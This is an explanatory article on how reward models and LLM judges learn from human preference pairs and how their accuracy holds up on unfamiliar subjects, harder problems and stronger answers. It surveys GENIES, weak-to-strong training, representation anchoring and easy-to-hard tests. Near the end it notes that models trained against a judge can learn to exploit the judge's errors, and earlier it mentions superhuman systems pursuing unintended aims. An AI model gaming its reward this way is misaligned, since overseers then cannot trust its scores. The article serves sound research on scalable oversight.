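# Judging AI outputs in domains where no human preference data exists yet

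## How a judge learns from preferences, and what a new domain lacks

Developers of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely on *judges*, which are models that score or compare an AI system's outputs. In training, the judge's score is a reward that the system learns to increase. In evaluation, the judge replaces people who would otherwise have to read thousands of answers. Many judges learned what counts as better from pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred.

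Those comparisons cover work that people have given language models for years, such as chat, summaries and everyday programming. AI systems now also carry out novel research, run for hours as agents that operate computers, and write code in settings few programmers know. For much of this work nobody has compared outputs, and for some of it no person could do so reliably. A developer who uses a judge on such work moves it from its *source domain*, the kind of work its training labels came from, to an *unseen domain*, for which it had no labels.

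### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it and a label that marks one answer as better. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on training language models, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other talks vaguely about light, the atmosphere "and stuff". Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of the same course that developers ask for comparisons because people can often pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. The label is only relative. Both answers may be wrong, as Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the label then marks the less wrong one.

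*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia gathered 40,476 comparisons. The prompts came from two public collections of chatbot conversations, and the two answers to each prompt came from different models in a pool of 17. Three to five annotators independently rated each pair on a six-step scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", and justified their rating in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not consult an LLM. More than 6,400 people took part. Science questions went to annotators with a relevant degree, code to people who had worked as software engineers, and other languages to fluent speakers.

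For each pair, the team then kept the three ratings closest to one another. It discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart or if any annotator had found neither answer valid. Agreement among the remaining ratings is very high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Some of this agreement results from the filtering, which removed the most disputed pairs, so a judge trained on such data learns from cases on which people agree.

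Even then, the labels are judgements that annotators make under instructions and time pressure. An annotator may reward a confident but wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

### From pairs to scores

A *reward model* is a judge trained on preference pairs to give each answer a numerical score. It is usually an existing language model with a small added output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into the score. Training also requires a rule that connects scores to choices, most commonly the Bradley-Terry model from 1952.

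Their model supposes that every item has a hidden strength *p*, and that A beats B with probability *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score *r*, which may be any number, gives the form that reward models use:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If two answers have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the first. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3.0 gives 95%.

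Developers fit the model by penalising it, for each pair, by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotators' choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotators chose the answer that scored 2.0, and 1.31 if they chose the other one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

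The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, and a raw score has no fixed meaning. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so training never compares an answer to a legal question with a piece of code. If both score 2.0, they aren't necessarily equally good. A high score on an unfamiliar kind of task isn't, by itself, evidence that the output is any good.

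*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further limits of the Bradley-Terry model. The model cannot represent ties (Wang and colleagues left theirs out of training). It assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, but people's choices do not always follow this pattern. It also reduces every quality of an answer to one number.

The last of these matters most for new domains, because the label records which answer won but not why. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if most winning answers in the data are rich in detail, training can raise the weight of detail on all prompts, even where it is irrelevant. Length is a familiar example, since a longer answer is more likely to contain what the annotator wanted.

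Suppose a reward model has learned to score answers by adding a bonus of 0.5 per hundred words to a score for substance. In the source domain the bonus does little harm, because the more thorough answer is usually the longer one. The developer then applies the model to a new kind of task, such as repairing a bug, where a correct answer takes one line. The correct repair scores 2.0 for substance and almost nothing for length. A wrong repair scores 1.0 for substance, but its 300 words of explanation add 1.5, for a total of 2.5. The length bonus therefore lowers the predicted preference for the correct repair from 73% to 38%. Testing on pairs from the source domain would have done little to reveal this problem, since longer answers there were usually better.

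### Judges that answer in text

An *LLM judge* is a language model that gives its verdict in words. In the simplest version, a developer shows a general-purpose model the question and both answers, tells it to act as an impartial judge, and asks for an explanation followed by a letter indicating the winner or a tie. This requires no preference pairs, so it can produce verdicts in any domain. Lambert reports that such prompted judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of judging, though they cost less to set up.

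Developers can also fine-tune an LLM judge by training it further on the task of judging. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with pairs whose correct verdict they already knew. A stronger model wrote several explanations and verdicts for each pair, and the researchers sorted these by whether the verdict was right. One training recipe had the judge imitate the right ones, and another had it learn from the contrast between right and wrong. Like a reward model, a judge trained this way has a source domain.

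The basic measure for either kind of judge is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which it picks the answer labelled better. Random guessing gives 50%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect it. An LLM judge reads both answers in one prompt, and their order affects its judgment considerably. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested that year's leading models on pairs of AI safety research proposals. Swapping the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

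For this reason, evaluators show the judge each pair in both orders. Baig and colleagues average the two results. Singh and colleagues use a stricter measure, consistent accuracy, which credits the judge only if it picks the right answer both times. The same judge can score differently depending on the measure. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 50% on pairwise accuracy if the order is random, and zero on consistent accuracy. A judge that picks at random each time gets 50% and 25%.

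### New questions and new answers

A domain can be new to a judge because the questions have changed, the answers have changed, or both. Singh and colleagues treat a judge's input as a question drawn from one distribution and two answers drawn from another. The question distribution covers subject matter and difficulty. The answer distribution covers style, the ability of the model that wrote the answers, and the quirks of that model's family.

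In their own experiment, only the answers change. They gave the same olympiad-style mathematics problems to a group of older or smaller models, which solved 17 to 26% of them per attempt, and to a newer group, which solved 42 to 50%. The questions are not new to a judge trained on the first group's answers, but the second group's solutions come from stronger models. Both new questions and stronger answers reduce accuracy. The answers change in this way whenever a developer releases a better model. Nvidia's dataset used answers from models that were popular in August 2024, so its labels don't cover answers from 2026 models. Lambert notes that developers try to collect labels on outputs of the model family they are training, because models differ in writing style.

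Only the questions are new when a familiar model answers questions on an unfamiliar subject, for instance when a judge trained on a model's general chat has to compare that model's answers about tax law. In a long agent run, both the request and the response are new, because the request is a project and the response is a *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's actions and observations.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the labelling rules may differ. Nvidia's annotators were instructed to check code for sufficient comments and an established style, criteria that don't apply to a poem. Even when two datasets have similar prompts and answers, their labels can reflect different definitions of "better".

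### Why the labels are missing

Some domains lack preference data only because nobody has collected it, a gap that money and time can close completely. The predecessor of Nvidia's dataset left out code and languages other than English. The 2025 version has 8,857 comparisons for code and 8,063 for other languages, because the company paid for them. Lambert estimates that a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks and much of the early material unusable.

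Preference labels also help where experts are scarce or slow, but each label takes more expert time. For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers and assigned four to each of 45 prompts. For every five prompts, a researcher spent 90 minutes working alone and another 60 discussing them with a colleague. That comes to about 90 hours of expert time for a benchmark of 92 comparisons.

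The same researchers are an example of experts who disagree. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues found mundane causes, such as a misread proposal, and substantive ones, such as different views on whether a technique would work. Paying people to read more carefully removes the mundane causes but does little about the substantive ones. For those, hiring more experts would mainly measure the split more precisely.

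In other cases the label depends on an outcome far in the future. Research on the risks of AI often forecasts how future systems will behave, and there is nothing to check those forecasts against today. The outcomes will eventually be known, but too late for anyone who needs a judge now. Outcomes that would be unsafe to observe are a worse problem. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares this problem to drug testing. Giving the drug to patients is the most informative test, but if it fails the patient dies. A test in a petri dish is safe but may not measure what matters. Likewise, no one can responsibly release a superhuman AI system that may pursue unintended aims just to learn whether the research behind it was sound, and more money or time would not change that. An idea for making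 models more capable may be as hard to judge on paper, but its effect eventually shows up in benchmark scores, which are safe to measure.

Finally, humans cannot reliably judge some work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that safety arguments for superhuman systems may rest on concepts people do not have and cannot follow. Paying for more labels on such work does not make the labels better, and averaging over many annotators removes only the errors they do not share.

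### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from *crisp* to *fuzzy*, using terms that mostly follow earlier work by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria. Success can be verified, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. These tasks hardly need human preferences, since a program can build the preference pairs by matching correct solutions with incorrect ones. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

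Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost no one could write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but anyone can check the answer. Bowkis and colleagues also put ordinary writing in this group, and preference pairs suit it. *Hard-to-supervise* tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Experts can also agree and be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it, and gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. If a panel of those physicists had compared papers on optics in 1880, their labels might have been consistent with one another and still wrong.

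A single task can also mix the types. Writing a program, for example, involves a crisp question of whether it passes its tests and a fuzzy one of whether a colleague could read it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches another for harmful behaviour. Someone or something has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret a given trajectory, and no mechanical check covers those decisions. The task still looks crisp, because the search either finds something or does not.

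## Transfer of a learned judge to unfamiliar subject matter

Training rewards a judge only for ranking the labelled pairs correctly, and many different rules rank the same pairs correctly. Accuracy on the source domain therefore doesn't show which rule the judge has learned. These rules can disagree on a new subject, and the judge's accuracy there then depends on which one it learned.

### Rules that agree on familiar data

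Suppose a judge has learned from pairs of Python programs in which one program works and the other has a bug. It may have learned the intended standard, that the better answer does what the user asked. It may instead have learned to prefer a style that the working programs happen to share, such as careful comments. Or it may favour text that resembles its *pretraining* data, the mostly internet text from which the underlying language model first learned to predict words. Researchers measure this resemblance by *perplexity*, which is low when a model can predict a text well. Working programs resemble the many working programs online, so the low-perplexity answer is usually the right one too.

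These rules lead to the same verdict on most Python pairs. Their verdicts differ when a correct answer is oddly written or when, like original research, it contains something few people have written before.

The link between an answer's length and whether people prefer it can reverse from one kind of data to another. In three helpfulness datasets that Le and colleagues used, the preferred answer is the longer one in 56 to 59% of pairs. In their three harmlessness datasets, the figure is 34 to 43%, presumably because a short refusal is often the safer reply. A judge that learned from the helpfulness data to pick the longer answer would do worse than chance on the harmlessness data.

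Removing a cue such as length is difficult. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that part of the link between length and reward is legitimate, since longer answers often contain more information. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes separating the features that determine quality from those that merely accompany it. The resulting reward model's average score hardly changed with length on mathematics problems, but those problems came from the source domain.

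A judge can also fail without having learned a wrong rule, if annotators in the new domain apply a different standard.

### The GENIES experiments

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually broad test of which rule reward models learn. They fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-30B on one dataset and tested it on another, using 69 such pairs, which they call distribution shifts. Most of the shifts are simply large, such as from cooking to mathematics or from English to Spanish. The rest are probes, in which a model that follows a particular wrong rule gives the wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues hoped developers could use such shifts to learn about conditions they cannot test directly, as engineers use wind tunnels.

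A low score on a new subject is ambiguous. The model may not know enough to judge the subject, or it may know enough and fail to apply it. To separate these, Clymer and colleagues define *elicitation*:

elicitation = S / T

Elicitation is S divided by T. S is the judge's accuracy on the target after fine-tuning on source data, and T is an estimate of the best accuracy the model can reach, obtained by fine-tuning it on up to 650 examples from the target itself. A judge fine-tuned on Python tasks scored 84% on questions about US history, with an elicitation of 87%. This puts T at about 97%, so the judge fell about 13 points short of the model's estimated best.

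A companion measure, *differential elicitation*, subtracts what the model could do with no fine-tuning at all:

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

Z is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the answer with the lower perplexity. If that rule scored 70% on the history questions, differential elicitation would be (84 − 70) / 97, or 14%. The pretrained model would then already account for most of the 84%. T is only an estimate, since fine-tuning on the target can teach the model new skills or let it exploit cues in the target data, so Clymer and colleagues removed the cues from some of the target datasets.

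Transfer was often good on the large shifts. A judge tuned on ordinary Python reached 96% elicitation on programs in a deliberately altered version of the language. However, judges tuned on general instructions and exam questions failed some of the probes. When a prompt made a simple request, forbade answering in capitals, and mentioned that the responder would get $100 for using capitals anyway, they preferred answers in capitals. They also favoured accurate answers when the prompt explicitly asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common misconceptions. All these mistakes could come from a judge that had learned to recognise how people on the internet typically respond, rather than to check whether an answer follows its instructions.

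The perplexity figures support the same conclusion. Across the target examples, the judge agreed with the low-perplexity rule slightly more often (70%) than with the correct labels (66%). Its accuracy on a target correlated strongly with the rule's accuracy there (0.7) and hardly at all with T (below 0.07).

The cause is less clear. Low perplexity picked the right answer 78% of the time in the source data for the large shifts, so the judge may have learned it as a cue. If so, the better the cue works in a source, the more of its mistakes a judge trained on that source should share, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship (a correlation of 0.2). They suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up features that are common in pretraining data, such as an agreeable persona, and that these features tend to come with low perplexity. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is also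 weak. The data may also contribute. ChatGPT wrote many of the bad answers in both sources and targets, under the same instruction to fail in ways that are hard to spot, so a judge may partly have learned to recognise ChatGPT's writing.

From the 69 shifts, the team selected 15 varied ones where ordinary fine-tuning transferred poorly and compared seven tuning methods on them. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy on these subjects when trained on data from them. When trained only on source data, its average differential elicitation was 4%, against a ceiling of roughly 48%. The best method, Mass Mean Shift, raised this to 12% but was still close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. It finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good answers from bad ones and scores new answers along it. Among models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, larger ones did better on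 the large shifts but on average no better on the probes.

### Preferences inherited from pretraining

LLaMA-30B is far behind current models, so its scores are now only of historical interest. But evidence that pretraining shapes a judge's verdicts has grown since. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score individual words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model had given its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. On 27 positively framed prompts like the one above, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words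 about relationships lower. On 27 negatively framed prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern was reversed.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original language models, before any preference training. It persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data, so the labels cannot be its source. The base model's tendencies seem to determine the reward model's judgments where the training pairs do not, as with many questions in an unseen domain. However, giving one-word answers about values is very different from judging code or research, and the study did not measure how much these inherited preferences reduce accuracy on such work.

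Judges that answer in text may have a similar weakness. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that LLM judges favour low-perplexity answers, possibly at the expense of factually better ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists further studies that link LLM judges' verdicts to familiarity.

### Moving between preference datasets

The labels in GENIES were mostly clear-cut, with good answers paired with plainly worse ones. A developer working in a new area may have to train a judge on flawed labels and then apply it in a different domain. Le and colleagues studied this combination using *weak-to-strong training*, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. This setup stands in for people supervising systems more capable than they are.

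Le and colleagues split the training pairs of a source dataset into two halves. A small model, the teacher, learned from the dataset's own labels on one half, then labelled the other half with probabilities, such as an 80% chance that the first answer is better. A larger model, the student, learned only from those probabilities. They tested both models on held-out pairs from the source and on two other datasets that neither model had seen. They used two teacher-student pairs, one of Llama models (1 billion and 8 billion parameters) and one of Qwen models (1.7 billion and 8 billion). The helpfulness datasets were Nvidia's HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. The harmlessness datasets were Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL. They did not test judges trained on helpfulness data on harmlessness data, or vice versa.

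Researchers usually report such results as *performance gap recovered*, which is the student's gain over its teacher divided by a ceiling model's gain over the same teacher. The ceiling model is the larger model trained on the dataset's own labels. This ratio becomes unreliable when the ceiling model scores barely higher than the teacher. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen teacher scored 87.97% and the ceiling model 88.05%. One student scored 89.20%, so its gain of 1.23 points counted as a recovered gap of 1,537.5%.

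Le and colleagues therefore add three measures based on plain differences. Writing A(model, dataset) for pairwise accuracy, S for the source and T for a target:

raw gain = A(student, S) − A(teacher, S)

out-of-distribution gain = A(student, T) − A(teacher, T)

net transfer score = out-of-distribution gain − max(0, A(teacher, S) − A(student, S))

The last one penalises a student that improves on the target by getting worse on the source. The table shows some of their results in percentage points. "Plain" training uses the teacher's labels unchanged. "Confidence-based" training also rewards the student for confident predictions, so that it copies fewer of the teacher's errors. In SEAM, the larger model writes reasons based on stated principles, and the smaller one then chooses the label. "Anchored" training is Le and colleagues' own remedy.

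| Student and training | Source | Target | Raw gain | Out-of-distribution gain | Net transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain | Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | +3.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, confidence-based | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | +1.23 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Llama, SEAM | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | −15.67 | +9.95 | −5.72 |
| Llama, plain | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | +1.71 | +1.46 | +1.46 |
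| Llama, anchored | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | +3.57 | +8.19 | +8.19 |
| Qwen, anchored | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | +0.33 | −2.61 | −2.61 |

The first two students improved on familiar data but did no better, or slightly worse, on unfamiliar data. A developer who looked only at the familiar data would have considered both students a success.

All these gains are measured relative to the teacher, so a student can show a gain and still be a poor judge. The plainly trained Llama student scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, little better than guessing. Its transfer score is positive only because the teacher did even worse.

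Weak labels explain little of this loss. The larger Llama model scored only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful when trained on HelpSteer3's human labels, compared with 72.6% when trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Across all combinations, changing the dataset lowered scores by 5.22 points on average, even with the original labels. Replacing those labels with a teacher's lowered scores by a further 1.15 points under plain training.

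The average combines very different results from the two groups. Based on the accuracies Le and colleagues report, changing the dataset lowered accuracy by about 8.4 points in the helpfulness group and 2.0 in the harmlessness group. Sometimes changing the dataset raised accuracy. The Llama model trained on RAIL's labels scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 89.3% for the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. But a judge trained on PKU-SafeRLHF lost almost 10 points on RAIL, so good transfer in one direction is not evidence of good transfer in the other.

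*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a similar pattern in separate experiments, where students rarely used the stronger model's abilities as fully after a shift as without one.

### Representation anchoring

Le and colleagues' remedy rests on a hypothesis about what goes wrong. The pretrained model, they suggest, already represents many features that are useful for judging answers, and fine-tuning on one source pulls these representations towards whatever works in that source. Their method, *representation anchoring*, limits this drift:

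1. Before training, make a frozen copy of the larger pretrained model.
2. For each training pair, run both answers through the student and the copy.
3. Compare the two models' internal states in the last layer, token by token, ignoring the prompt. The average squared difference is the anchoring loss.
4. Add this to the ordinary preference loss with a small weight (0.0001 in the main experiments), and update only the student.
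5. Discard the copy after training, so that using the judge costs no more than before.

Training took about 14% longer. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, accuracy on Anthropic Helpful rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, about what the model achieved with the original human labels. Across all settings, anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons on the three measures. However, when the Llama student moved from Anthropic Helpful to HelpSteer3, anchoring gained only 2.08 points over the teacher, while plain training gained 4.59.

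To check whether anchoring does more than limit training, Le and colleagues compared it with simpler restrictions in the HelpSteer3 setting. Stopping early and training fewer parameters both helped, but less than anchoring did. Penalising changes to the model's parameters, rather than to its internal states, worked better on UltraFeedback (a gain of 9.03 against 7.93) but much worse on Anthropic Helpful (4.16 against 8.19). Heavier anchoring kept the student closer to the original model but generally lowered its accuracy, so learning the task evidently requires some drift.

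This supports the idea that fine-tuning overwrites general features with source-specific ones. It is compatible with GENIES, where resemblance to pretraining data caused judges to err, because a pretrained model can represent both the intended standard and a misleading one. Anchoring preserves both but doesn't ensure that the judge uses the intended one.

The Qwen student failed most clearly when moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, where it scored 56.8%, below its teacher's 59.4%. Changing the anchoring weight or the layer did not solve the problem. The larger Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's human labels also scored below the small teacher, at 58.4%, so weak labels can't be the whole cause, and drift probably isn't either. The two datasets may reflect different preferences. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful,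 and the annotators worked under different rules. Le and colleagues cannot separate these causes because prompts, answers and labelling rules all changed at once.

The shift is also mild, because both datasets consist of chatbot answers that people compared for helpfulness. The cases that matter most, such as moving from one research field to another or from chat to long agent runs, involve much larger changes.

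### How the judge produces its score

The design of a judge affects transfer too. A standard reward model has a separate scoring layer. A developer can do without one by reading a score from the language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y for prompt x, π_ref is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and any model trained this way contains an *implicit* reward model of this kind. A reward model with a scoring layer is called *explicit*.

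Researchers had repeatedly found that implicit reward models transfer worse than explicit ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace this to implicit models' reliance on particular words. If the chosen answer in a training pair is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No", training an implicit model raises the probability of "Yes". The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so the probability of "Sure" may fall, which lowers its score even though it means the same as "Yes". An explicit model computes its score from the internal state at the end of the answer. "Yes" and "Sure" produce similar states, so training that raises one score tends to raise the other. For a simplified case with one-word answers and fixed internal states, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on words that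 did not appear in training, whereas an explicit one can rank them correctly.

The researchers confirmed this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement and the rejected answers expressed disagreement. Both explicit and implicit judges ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit judges' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit judges' accuracy fell to about 2%.

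They also ruled out the rival explanation that an implicit model has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model on a puzzle whose correct answer is a closed route visiting every point of a network exactly once. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but could not produce any.

Wording is only part of what changes in a new domain, however. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of judge on UltraFeedback, using six language models, and obtained these average accuracies:

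| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models were worse on new wording but clearly better on new subjects, so the common claim that they transfer worse holds for wording but not for subject matter in general. Razin and colleagues leave open why they did better on new subjects. The advantage was also unreliable, because judges of both kinds trained on mathematics scored barely above 50% on chat and code.

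A judge that writes its verdict as "A" or "B" can transfer better than one with a scoring layer. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same Llama model on the same 400,000 comparisons. On pairs from the same source as the training data, the judge with the scoring layer was more accurate (69.3% against 66.8%). On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs from other sources, the judge that wrote its verdict was more accurate (80.0% against 74.1%), so choosing a design by its accuracy on familiar pairs would have meant choosing the worse one for RewardBench. Wang, Gan and colleagues suspect that the scoring layer makes it too easy to fit the training data closely.

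### Unfamiliar preferences

In all these tests the judge had to work out what counts as better. A developer could instead state the standard in the prompt, which should help if the judge has learned to follow stated requirements. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 judges on this ability. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. They then wrote four versions of each task's prompt, so that each answer was the most suitable for one version. For a question about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for a workshop with teenagers.

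As a baseline, a judge that ignored the stated preference would rank the four answers the same way for every version of the prompt. Each answer is the best one for exactly one version, so this judge would get 50% of the pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time. The best judge reached 69.97% on pairs, and no judge picked the best of four more than 49.27% of the time. The judges took some account of what the prompts asked for, but they often followed a general notion of a good answer instead. This fits the explanation that judges learn a style from their source domain. A lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since Zhou and Li had checked that the answers to mathematics and coding tasks were correct, and the judges still did no better there than in chat.

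Zhou and Li also compared an explicit and an implicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family. The explicit model scored 62.7% on pairs. The implicit model scored 55.4%, not far above the score of a judge that ignores the preference. The test used ordinary subjects and varied the preferences, so this result doesn't contradict the implicit models' advantage on mathematics and code.

Larger models did not solve the problem. Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model, ranked all four answers at once and was almost exactly as accurate as the best reward model, which has 8 billion parameters. But when Zhou and Li reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, Qwen3-235B's ranking stayed the same in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the reward model. Language models wrote all the answers and the tailored prompts, and Zhou and Li do not know whether requests from real users would produce the same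 ranking of judges.

Another option is to show the judge a few comparisons by the people whose preferences are new to it. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that, for a very simple model of this kind, labels that only record which answer won are not always enough. For some people, the model's predictions stay wrong however many comparisons it sees, because the labels do not directly record how strongly a person prefers one answer. The time each person took to decide carries information about that strength, and adding it removes the error in their model.

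## Transfer from easier tasks and weaker answers to harder and stronger ones

Even within one subject, a judge may have to assess work more advanced than the labeled examples it was trained on. Those examples may cover school mathematics when the task is to grade olympiad solutions, or answers from last year's models when a newer model wrote the ones being judged. People can label easy problems reliably, so if a judge trained on those labels stays accurate on harder problems, developers could use it to supervise work that nobody can label.

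### Why judging might transfer upward

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply the proposed factors to check them. A single step in a long, hard solution may also be no harder than a step in an easy one. A judge that can spot an invalid step in school algebra may therefore also spot one in an olympiad solution that it could not have written.

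Razin and colleagues, who found that their implicit reward model recognised routes it could not produce, also prove a general version of this result. They call a reward model a verifier if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one by at least a margin δ. Under the formula for an implicit model's score, training to a margin of exactly δ multiplies the odds of a correct answer against an incorrect one by only e^(δ/β), where β is the constant in that formula. If δ equals β, a model that used to write a correct answer once in a billion attempts would now write one about 2.7 times in a billion, even though it would score every correct answer above every incorrect one.

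In practice, however, LLM judges often check an answer by solving the problem themselves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The judges rejected more of the correct solutions when the problems were harder. They tended to compare each solution with their own answer, so a judge whose answer was wrong would reject a correct solution. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge had reached a wrong answer of its own.

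On hard mathematics, more capable judges helped little, and accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Current models can solve much harder problems than these judges could, so judging now fails at a higher level of difficulty, but any judge that checks answers by solving the problems will still fail at some level.

### Judges trained on easier problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested transfer from easier to harder problems on MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They used solutions and labels only for levels 1 to 3, and treated levels 4 and 5 as problems that nobody had solved. Their models were versions of Llemma, a mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The judges scored each step of a solution, and the best judges also scored the final answer.

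The researchers first used a judge to choose among many solutions to the same problem. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, while weighted voting adds up the judge's scores for each answer and picks the one with the highest total. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while two give 15 and score 0.7 each. Majority voting picks 12, but weighted voting picks 15, by 1.4 to 0.6.

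Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on the hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, weighted voting raised the larger model's score to 52.5% on a 500-problem test covering all levels. Majority voting over 256 solutions had reached 46.0%. The same approach worked for code, where a judge trained on introductory programming tasks picked the best of 16 programs and raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success on interview-level tasks from 3.3% to 10.7%.

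Sun and colleagues then trained models against the judge, with weaker results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems of all levels, using known answers for the easy ones and only the judge's scores for the hard ones. Its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones, a gain of about seven problems out of 260. With better starting data, the best model reached 34.0% overall, against 33.0% for an earlier model that had learned from all levels. But another training method also reached 34.0% without using any hard problems. When the researchers added hard problems to that method, accuracy on them fell to 10.7%, below the model's starting accuracy of 14.9%. Models trained against a judge can learn to exploit its errors, which may have happened here.

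The experiments therefore support using such a judge to select solutions more than using it to teach a model harder mathematics. The ability to produce solutions also transferred beyond the easy levels better than the argument for judges would suggest. Models that learned to solve problems from only the easy levels scored at most 3.2 points below models that learned from all levels.

### Later tests of easy-to-hard transfer

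MATH's levels reflect what people find difficult. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, instead measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. The Rasch model has the same form as Bradley-Terry. They sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the others.

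Training helped most on groups similar in difficulty to the training data. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and some models did worse than with no training. The pattern held for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered questions rather than judging answers, so the result does not contradict Sun and colleagues' findings about judges. It suggests that a test with only easy and hard levels can hide how quickly transfer fades.

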